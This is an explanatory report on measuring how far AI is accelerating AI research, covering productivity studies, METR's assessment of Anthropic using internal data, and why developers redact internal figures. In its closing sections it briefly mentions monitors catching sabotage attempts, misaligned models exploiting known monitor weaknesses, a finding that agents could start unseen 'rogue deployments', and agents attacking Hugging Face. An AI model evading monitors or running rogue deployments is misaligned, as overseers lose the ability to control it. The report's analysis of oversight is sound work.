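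**Parallel work.** When people do tasks at the same time, only the slowest task holds up the project. If one person spends five weeks writing code while another spends three weeks preparing data, and the two then spend two weeks analysing the results, the project takes seven weeks. Using AI to prepare the data three times faster would not shorten the project, although the formula would give a gain of 25%.

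Agents can also save time by working in parallel with each other. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, but The Next Web reports that nine of them worked in parallel. If they shared the work equally, each worked for less than four days. A single agent working at the same speed would have needed more than a month.

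This approach works best when many attempts can run independently and a score shows which ones succeeded. In this experiment, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

**New tasks.** AI can create new work as well as speed up existing work. If a 100-hour project also needs ten hours of reading agents' logs, the speedup in the first example falls from 1.24 times to 1.10 times. Tasks that are worth doing only because of AI, like the 800 fixes at Anthropic, don't make the original project faster, so a developer should count their value separately.

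**Compute limits.** Staff hours leave out the time researchers spend waiting for experiments. For example, a project might have 30 days of human work and 30 days of training runs that can't overlap with it. If the human work goes 5.3 times faster, the project takes about 36 days instead of 60, which is 1.7 times faster. If AI also halves the length of the runs, the project takes about 21 days, which is 2.9 times faster than the original 60. Compute therefore limits the speed-up less if AI makes experiments more efficient.

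Calculating progress from shares of work requires so many adjustments that it is better to measure progress directly. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how much less compute a company needs each year to reach the same test score. The main difficulty is attributing the improvement to automated research, because better data or larger training runs could also produce it. METR similarly compared rates of improvement over time and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

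### From more code to more software

Gains can also disappear between stages of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, using public records and Microsoft's internal data on who had adopted which tools. They studied autocomplete (which suggests code as a person types), agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that complete a task on their own.

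Developers who adopted all three wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. The reported gain could therefore range from 30% to more than 1,600%, depending on whether it was measured in releases or lines of code.

The researchers compared each adopter with a similar developer in the same calendar week one year earlier, because many people with no visible AI use may be using it privately. They also applied the method to coding tools without AI, to check that it didn't find large gains whenever people adopted something new. But developers chose when to adopt the tools. Someone who starts using an agent because a big project is about to begin would have produced more code anyway, and matching on past activity can't fully remove that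 problem.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. How well one can replace the other is the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. They estimate 0.25, which is close to that. If the two inputs have equal weight and start at 1, a stage's output *Y* from *X* units of AI-assisted work and *H* units of human effort is

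$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

With human effort unchanged, doubling the AI-assisted work raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%, and any further increase adds at most a fraction of a percent. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows why a large increase in code can have so little effect on the next stage.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more use either. Across the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use during the first three months after launch. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

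Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar contrast between AI's share of work and the gain in output. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (small units of a program) in more than 30 million commits. AI wrote an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States. If people would not otherwise have written any of those functions, AI would have raised the total by about 41%. The estimated gain in quarterly output in the accompanying dataset, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), is only 3.6%. The comparison is rough because output there means online code contributions rather than functions, but AI seems mostly to have written code that people would otherwise have written themselves.

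These studies add to the doubts about treating Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code as a measure of research, but they don't show how large the real gain is. Demirer and colleagues leave out internal-only software, which would include most of the code that a developer uses to train models. That code can be valuable even if it is never released. The number of releases can also understate progress, because a team that publishes a new version every month might put twice as many improvements into each one.

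### From a developer's staff to everyone else

Anthropic's staff work with Claude in conditions that few customers share. CSET's report gives two reasons why researchers at AI companies may gain more from AI than other people. They know their models' strengths and weaknesses, so they can choose suitable tasks, and they develop and test models on AI research because it is the work they know best. One employee at the workshop described using internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. A hospital administrator who bought the same model would probably have neither the tools nor a comparable task.

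Staff and customers also differ in what they have access to. If staff have a model that customers will get months later, comparing the two groups on the same day partly compares the models. Staff may also have agents with access to the whole codebase and someone nearby who can fix a tool when it fails. CSET quotes Anthropic as saying that its security engineers give Claude Code error reports and documentation during incidents, and that they resolve problems that usually take 10 to 15 minutes about three times as quickly. A company with old software and no documentation might gain much less from the same tool.

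A developer's employees may want the company's main product to look good, which could affect how they use and describe it. They may also use it for more tasks than a customer would, because customers pay for every token. Their experience is still real, but some of those tasks might not be worth the price to a customer.

Estimates of how AI tools affect outside developers' productivity vary widely. Demirer and colleagues cite METR's 2025 randomised trial, in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% less productive, and studies that found gains of 35% to 40%. In their own data, less active developers gained more than active ones. If that pattern holds at AI companies, a typical outside programmer might gain more than a busy Anthropic engineer from the same tool, so internal figures could overstate or understate the gains outside.

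Some internal findings are easy for a customer to test. Anthropic reviewed past failures of its Claude website and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before the code went live. A bank, for example, could run the same reviewer on its own old code and count how many known bugs it catches. The bank would also need to count false alarms, because a reviewer that flags every change would catch all the bugs but be useless. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions can't replace such tests, because it didn't compare the sessions with the same work done without AI.

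Whole industries may take longer to benefit than individual users. CSET describes a possible shortage of "last-mile" data, the detailed records a model needs to learn a particular real-world job. AI companies have plenty of data about AI research but much less about farming or running a factory. A developer could therefore automate most of its own research before its models had much effect on other industries.

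### Why experts read the same figures differently

Better figures may not settle how far automated AI research will go. CSET held its workshop in July 2025, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They tended to talk past one another because they had different assumptions about how automation works, which the report sorts into four models:

- **Explosion.** AI takes over more and more of the research, and each improvement makes the next one come faster. Bottlenecks appear but don't last.
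- **Fizzle.** AI also takes over more of the research, but further improvements become so hard to find that capabilities level off early.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates some activities, such as writing code, but not others, such as coming up with new research programmes. The second group limits the overall pace.
- **Expanding pie.** Each time AI takes over a task, progress turns out to need new kinds of work that only people can do. Research may go very fast, but people remain central to it.

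A rise in Anthropic's automation index fits all of these. The index could even follow the same path under the first two, since they differ in how much further progress the automated work produces. Someone who accepts the Amdahl model could expect the same rise to stop once AI has taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check.

People who expect slow AI progress and people who expect fast progress can both explain away unwelcome evidence, according to CSET. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, the first group could point to a lack of general intelligence, while the second could blame poor software tools. When AI takes over more tasks, the first group can reply that those tasks were unusually easy to automate. CSET concludes that it may be difficult to detect an extreme acceleration in advance, or to rule one out.

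Some combinations of evidence would still favour one model over another. If the index kept rising but the decline in the compute needed for a given test score stopped accelerating, the explosion model would look less likely. If researchers kept reporting new tasks that AI couldn't do, the expanding pie model would look more likely. Neither result would be conclusive, because a bottleneck might disappear the following year.

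The participants still thought better indicators were worth collecting. CSET marks three as both especially valuable and feasible to collect now: the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measurements of progress in AI R&D, and researchers' impressions of how automation is going. It also marks the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate as especially valuable, but not as feasible to collect now. The gap between internal and public models is feasible to collect but not among the most valuable indicators.

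The report's main questions are which parts of the work still need people and how their collaboration with AI is changing, and it uses researchers' impressions to answer them. Staff surveys have been unreliable measures of productivity, but a researcher can probably describe which decisions she had to make herself last week much more accurately than she can estimate how many times faster she works.

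Spending and hiring patterns have neither mark, although Chan and colleagues rate capital share as highly feasible to track. The difference may partly reflect who has to collect the data, since an outsider can't calculate capital share unless the company shares figures it may regard as commercial secrets.

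## What did outside evaluators find when they saw a company's internal data?

METR used developers' private data in two studies in 2026, one across four companies and one at Anthropic alone. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out the plan for the first. METR would assess the risk of losing control of AI systems for each company as a whole rather than for each model, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. It would use evidence of real-world effects, tests of the most advanced models, extrapolation, and information it requested from the companies.

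METR's *Frontier Risk Report* covers February and March 2026 and came out on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest in-house models for it. The report assesses whole companies, which suits internal deployment because a review that a developer commissions for a product launch won't cover a model it never launches. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies have provided it with access and tokens.

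METR also needed internal records to estimate how much AI was speeding up a company's research. It studied them at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its assessment on 5 November.

### What METR saw

Anthropic gave METR its internal models' benchmark scores, along with sample tasks and how much agents spent on them. METR also received historical data on training efficiency, training compute by area, headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances. To study AI's part in the work, METR had counts of code and pull requests, agents' inference spending over time, staff surveys by team, and internal documents on research that AI had contributed autonomously. Zvi quotes the full list in his commentary.

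METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on a wide range of topics that excluded particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information because it considered it too sensitive. Even so, METR says the company shared a lot more than it expected, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else about measuring the company's acceleration. They met often with METR's staff, collected data, did analysis and gave feedback. Their help probably kept METR from misreading some records, but an outside assessor who relies on a company's own experts may adopt their assumptions.

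### How METR estimated the rate of progress

METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence METR could publish is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models all score near zero on a hard test and later ones all score near 100%.

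hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a common version of the method, the chance that model *m* solves a task from benchmark *b* is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty solves half the tasks. If $a_b$ is 1 and its capability is two units above the difficulty, it solves 88%. The statistician finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and can then compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as enough other results connect them.

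Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal scores to the public ones, so a model's scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable.

Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores over time, one before and one after a dividing date, and dividing the second slope by the first. With October 2025 as the dividing date, METR estimates this ratio at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that ratio, an index that used to rise ten points a year would have risen about 19 points in the past year. On benchmarks, Anthropic appears to have made as much progress in that year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to METR's report, as quoted in the Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*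 (2026).

METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval for the index because the interval reflects how well the lines fit the scores, while the range also allows for the index being a poor measure of capabilities. METR's staff disagreed, and the estimate of about twice the earlier rate is the view of most of those who worked on the project.

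The ratio depends on the earlier period as much as on the recent one. METR acknowledges reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually low. If 10 points a year was unusually slow and 13 was normal, a rate of 19 points would be about 1.5 times normal instead of 1.9. The ratio also depends on the date that divides the two periods. An analyst who chooses the date where the scores seem to bend will find some acceleration even when the bend is due to chance, especially with only a few models on either side.

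METR gives two other reasons why it may have overestimated the acceleration. The index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world impact. Automating more research tasks could also speed up progress again.

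### What the unreleased models changed

Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration only from 1.7 to 1.9 times, but it did more to clarify the shape of the trend. With public models alone, the scores could have come from a single jump when Mythos appeared.

Suppose the index rose ten points a year until October 2025. A model from April 2026 would be ten points ahead of the one from October if the rate then doubled, or if the rate stayed the same and one breakthrough added five points. By October 2026, the lead would be 20 points with the doubled rate and 15 with the single breakthrough, so evaluators would need results from models later than April to tell the two explanations apart.

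Anthropic finished training the three unreleased models between July and October 2026, a period for which the explanations predict different scores. The models' scores are strong evidence against a single jump, but three models are too few to rule out two or three separate jumps that happen to look like a steeper line.

A trend that mixes public and internal models also needs to date them all the same way. Suppose a company finishes training one model in July 2025 and releases it in October, then finishes a model that scores 20 points higher in October 2026. A chart that uses the first model's release date and the date the second finished training shows 20 points of progress in a year. But the models were finished 15 months apart, so the actual rate is 16 points a year.

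### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. Anthropic was using more compute every year, but it had been doing so before October 2025. If a company's compute triples each year and its index rises ten points a year, another tripling doesn't explain a rise of 19 points.

Causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025. As Rodriguez describes the reasoning, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

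The 80% is a share of the increase in speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the additional 0.9. Without that contribution, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. The figure may also leave out some of AI's help, because staff were already using Claude Code before the earlier period ended in October 2025, and any speed they gained from it then is part of the baseline.

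Readers can't see most of the reasoning behind the 80%, so they have to rely mainly on what staff told METR. In informal Slack polls in October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gives these polls very little weight, but it considers the interviews and surveys together consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

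In the interviews, staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. This fits Anthropic's September index, in which Claude led about a quarter of the work and did none of it autonomously. METR understands that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. But ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's researchers described significant "signs of life", which suggested to METR that such contributions could come soon.

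METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months. It considered limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data, and found no convincing evidence that any would be a significant bottleneck. METR isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times over eleven weeks as it received more detailed information. The information that Anthropic withheld might have changed its view again.

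### Does the assessment contradict Anthropic's own findings?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its R&D, and the acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI rather than to compute or other inputs. Rodriguez says that by the time Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

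In its August risk report, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. Zvi notes that the company's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document that accompanied the model, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times. That estimate is consistent with METR's figure of 1.9, though it wasn't a finding that progress had doubled. METR was also writing six weeks later and had data from newer models.

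The policy and METR's assessment also compare the recent rate of progress with different baselines. METR used the average rate over an earlier 19-month period, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic averaged 10 points a year but once sustained 12, a rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest. But AI may already have been helping towards the end of METR's earlier period. If so, the rate without AI was lower than METR's baseline, and progress may have more than doubled by the policy's test.

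Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's estimate alone isn't precise enough to show whether the company has crossed it, because the interval includes both 1.7 and 2.3.

The August risk report is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. METR read the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to ETV Bharat. Different dates can't explain this disagreement, because METR was judging the report's account of the period it covered.

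### What can a reader infer from hidden evidence?

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version. METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and to publish its high-level conclusions about risk freely. These terms appear in a German translation of the report's opening, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

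Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal given the stakes.

Readers lost much less to redactions in an earlier case. Anthropic showed METR the full text of its Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6, whose public version had five redactions. METR (2026) considered the redactions' scope, Anthropic's reasons for them, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. In the March edition of that review, METR concluded that revealing the five passages would have hurt Anthropic without significantly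 improving the public's understanding of the risk.

The number of redactions doesn't show how much evidence readers are missing, though, because a company can leave evidence out when it writes a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report on automated R&D had no specific redactions for METR to assess. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the company hadn't published.

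A reader who can't see the evidence has to treat METR's conclusion as expert testimony. How much it should change the reader's mind depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it were real. If METR would also report one 20% of the time when it wasn't, the reader's estimate should rise to

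$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 63\%$$

If METR would make that mistake only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 77%. Seeing the evidence would help readers judge which error rate is more realistic.

There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement here. It doesn't take payment, and it was free to publish its conclusions. Its judgement is also more persuasive because it changed its mind after seeing the data. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research tends to get harder and progress depends heavily on compute. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

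But much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic are very unsure how to combine it, so another competent team might have reached a different conclusion from the same data. The ratio from the index deserves more weight than the 80% or the search for bottlenecks, because it has a published interval and a method that others can criticise.

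Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers. If it applied that rule consistently, it probably removed more evidence for the acceleration than against it, since rivals would most like to know what made the research faster. The published case for the acceleration would then be weaker than the complete one. But rivals could also save a lot of money by learning which methods had failed, so some of the redacted evidence may point to slower progress.

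Comments by people who have read only the public report don't add independent evidence. Cotra works at METR, but she didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report, so her view of the threshold is based on the public version. Sam McCandlish, who has inside knowledge as the Anthropic co-founder overseeing its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

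His agreement is useful, but he isn't neutral, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and fast progress might attract investors as well as alarm regulators. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Under the terms Anthropic announced in October for METR's embedded evaluators, the company can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may question them in public, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

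On 5 November McCandlish also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against the scaling policy. The most useful addition would be a comparison with the policy's own baseline, the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much.

### How much faster would researchers have to work?

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than that. Her argument starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates:

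$$g_{\text{total}} = g_{\text{algorithms}} + g_{\text{compute}}$$

If algorithms and compute each contribute 1 unit of growth a year, the total is 2. For the total to double to 4 while compute still contributes 1, algorithms have to contribute 3, so they must improve three times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two thirds of the growth instead of half, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra puts the likely range at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

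Finding better algorithms takes compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra uses a simple model, known as Cobb–Douglas, in which both matter equally:

$$\text{rate of discovery} \propto \text{labour}^{1/2} \times \text{experiment compute}^{1/2}$$

With the same compute, labour has to increase fourfold for discoveries to come twice as fast, and ninefold for them to come three times as fast. Keeping up the faster pace also takes more and more labour, because the easiest discoveries come first. Cotra therefore guesses that AI might now have to speed up researchers about tenfold. That would give each researcher ten days of working time for every day that passes, which would help more than hiring nine colleagues for each of them.

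Redwood Research had estimated that doubling progress would take about five times as much labour, and Anthropic had estimated about forty times. Her guess is between the two. The exponent in her model could account for much of the difference. If labour's exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate of discovery takes about 39 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Nobody outside the companies has the data to choose between these exponents with any confidence.

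Cotra finds it notable that her tenfold guess is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. The match is weak support, because her estimate could easily be several times higher or lower and METR has little confidence in the polls. If Anthropic is right in estimating that it would need a fortyfold gain to double its progress, even a real twelvefold gain would be too small.

She also warns that the acceleration could compound, since faster researchers would build better models, which would make the researchers faster still. She writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR claims only that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

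### Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that we can learn much about real research from benchmark trends. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which leaves out much of the messiness of ordinary work. Naam cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which he says show agents succeeding only at much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. He measures a task's length by the time a person would need, and compares the length at which AI succeeds 80% of the time. At OpenAI, this length grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's benchmark work had predicted.

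This is a good reason not to treat a doubling on Anthropic's index as a doubling of everything its models can do. METR similarly limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. But the evidence comes from other companies, and Naam acknowledges that Anthropic hasn't released data of the same detail and quality. Both findings could also be true, since Anthropic's models might be improving twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers while agents at OpenAI still struggle with long, messy projects.

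Revenue is an imperfect independent check, even though customers pay for results and not for benchmark scores, because growth in the total depends on the mix of companies. Todd (2026) finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold so far in 2026. Anthropic has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it.

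Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue rises from 11 to 45 in the first year and to 222.5 in the second. The growth of combined revenue speeds up from 4.1-fold to 4.9-fold, although neither company is growing faster than before.

Anthropic could test Naam's objection more directly with its own records. It could take a random sample of the tasks that staff gave to agents each month, estimate how long each would have taken a person, and have people check which ones the agents completed. If the length of the tasks that agents could complete at a given success rate grew faster after October 2025 than before, the acceleration on the index would also appear in the company's daily work.

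## Which internal figures might be withheld from the public, and on what grounds?

Developers have six main grounds for withholding a figure about internal use: publishing it may reveal a trade secret, show rivals how to go faster, provoke a race, expose a security weakness, invade employees' privacy, or embarrass the company. Hiding security weaknesses protects the public as well as the company. Slowing rivals and avoiding a race might also protect the public, but they protect the company's lead as well. Privacy protects employees, and trade secrecy and avoiding embarrassment mainly protect the company.

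A company may say it is withholding a figure for security when it is really worried about embarrassment, and people who can't see the figure will find it hard to tell.

### Trade secrets

Competitors could save a lot of money by learning how a developer uses its compute. If they knew it had moved half its chips to a new kind of training, they could copy the decision without paying for the experiments behind it. Charnock and colleagues note that even details of how a developer's models are related could alert competitors to a large training run well before release. Secrecy also has some benefit for everyone else, since companies have less reason to pay for research that rivals can copy immediately.

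Rivals and risk assessors often want the same information. For example, knowing how long a company lets agents run without human steering would show rivals part of how it works, and would help assessors judge how much damage an agent could do before anyone noticed. Such overlaps can lead to arguments and redactions, according to a person familiar with developers' past dealings with evaluators, cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

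Trade secrecy is a better reason to withhold a figure from the public than from an auditor who has promised not to reveal it. Developers still worry that evaluators will take secrets to rivals. Reuters reports that they have discussed having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. METR (2026) protects what companies tell it by sorting the information into six confidentiality levels, which also limits how many of its staff know each secret.

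Some developers want to withhold information even from their assessors. OpenAI can withhold it from Apollo Research on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Almost any internal record contains some intellectual property, so IP protection could cover nearly anything an assessor asks for.

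### Helping rivals and provoking a race

ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic defended its redactions to METR's November assessment partly by arguing that the details could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. If so, publishing them could bring dangerous capabilities before anyone has adequate safeguards. This is a good argument for hiding the causes of a speed-up, but a weaker one for hiding its size. If a rival heard that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it would learn that this is possible, but not how to do it.

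Anthropic would want to hide its methods from competitors even if the methods posed no danger, so someone outside the company would have to judge whether a particular detail was dangerous. That judgement would need updating, because a method stops being worth hiding once rivals have found it themselves.

Publishing a figure can provoke a race between developers even if it reveals nothing about their methods. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a developer announced a large shift of compute towards internal use, competitors might feel they had to speed up their own automated research. They still consider the overall risk of their proposals causing a race minimal, because regulators and outside experts would be better able to oversee developers. Their reasoning depends on regulators being able to act on what they learn.

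Secrecy can also cause a race. If a developer uses 10% of its inference internally but a rival fears the figure is 30%, publishing the real figure could calm the rival. The race argument is also a weak reason to redact details once the main finding is public. Competitors already know that METR thinks Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace, which is probably more alarming than most of the missing details.

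### Security weaknesses

Security is the best reason for keeping some figures from the public. If a developer announced that its monitor caught 95% of attempts to steal data but only 40% of attempts to sabotage experiments, an attacker would know which to try. Charnock and colleagues point out that a misaligned model could use such information too. They therefore distinguish safeguards, such as monitors, from alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves. Describing how a company trains its models to behave well usually doesn't reveal a specific weakness.

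Security is rarely a reason to withhold everything, though. Chan and colleagues consider overall results from oversight tests less sensitive than breakdowns that reveal particular ways to attack. The developer in the example could publish its average detection rate and give the separate rates to auditors.

Hiding a weakness from everyone can also delay its repair. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. A developer has much less reason to keep such a weakness secret once it has been fixed.

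### Staff privacy

Some of the most informative internal data would come from monitoring employees' work. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that software for tracking researchers' time could raise privacy concerns, and that publishing salaries could cause awkwardness among coworkers.

Publishing only averages solves most of this, except in small groups. If a five-person team earns $900,000 each on average, and the average falls to $800,000 after one person leaves, anyone who knows who left can work out that person's pay:

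$$5 \times 900{,}000 - 4 \times 800{,}000 = 1{,}300{,}000$$

A company might withhold the average pay of a small team to protect its employees' privacy. When one person joins or leaves, anyone who knows the team's size and its average pay before and after can calculate that person's pay, assuming the others' pay didn't change. The company could prevent this by publishing averages only for large groups. Privacy is a poor reason to hide the number of researchers, which outsiders can already estimate from LinkedIn.

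### Embarrassment

The best argument for withholding figures that would embarrass a company is that the company may otherwise stop looking for problems. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer under pressure to publish might avoid examining its own practices too closely, and that confidential reviews can make developers more open. METR and Redwood Research faced a similar problem when they investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Reuters reports that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this concern affected how they wrote and redacted their report, though they stood by their findings.

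However, the public most needs the figures that make a company look bad. If five developers' monitors catch 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of test attacks, the average is 70%. If only the best two publish, the public sees an average of 85%.

Financial Express' *Question mark over AI giants' audits* argues that protecting technical details should be kept separate from protecting a company's reputation. It suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise decide what to remove where publication could enable harm. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions, and any important disagreement.

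Developers have sometimes allowed evaluators to publish unflattering conclusions. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people knowing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from redactions that the report discloses, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

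### How sensitive is each metric?

Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of their fourteen metrics and give two the highest rating. One is the distribution of compute, because it would show how a developer's resources compare with its competitors' and how productive its research is. In 2024, many developers stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training, the first stage of training. The other is AI's part in high-stakes decisions, because it would reveal the company's strategy and how it makes decisions.

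Capital share is rated as moderately sensitive because it shows how a developer divides its R&D spending but doesn't directly reveal its techniques or what its models can do. Staff surveys have low sensitivity because the answers are subjective and of little use to competitors. Some companies may publish good results to attract recruits.

Data on how researchers spend their time has low to moderate sensitivity, which rises as the categories become more detailed. Sensitivity is moderate to high for data on defects in AI's work, subversion incidents, agents' permissions, and the number of researchers and their performance.

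These ratings combine several grounds, so a high rating doesn't by itself justify secrecy. Chan and colleagues consider defect figures sensitive because they could reveal poor oversight and raise safety concerns, but those are also reasons for the public to want them. Publishing permission lists could expose security weaknesses, though a general statement, such as whether agents can change production code on their own, would be safer.

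The paper recommends that governments develop confidential reporting for four of the metrics: compute, capital share, high-stakes decisions and subversion incidents. The reports could consist of industry-wide totals.

### A framework for disclosure

Charnock and colleagues sort the information developers should disclose into four categories. For each category, they propose giving the public a general account and giving auditors and regulators the sensitive details through secure channels.

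| Category | What it covers | For the public | Confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models compare with released ones, benchmark scores, use of compute | Scores and a summary of compute | Detailed compute figures, and how models are related until after a short delay |
| Usage | Tasks, autonomy, human review | Kinds of task | Where in the training process models work, and how much autonomy they have |
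| Safety mitigations | Safeguards and attempts to defeat them | A general description | How specific safeguards work, and their weaknesses |
| Governance | Forbidden uses, access, responses to incidents | General policies | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

They propose a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Because publishing everything would have costs, they would start with four disclosures:

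- **Which worrying behaviours the developer monitors, and how it plans to respond.** Developers that follow the EU's code of practice already have to report serious incidents, so sharing this privately with US regulators would add little work.
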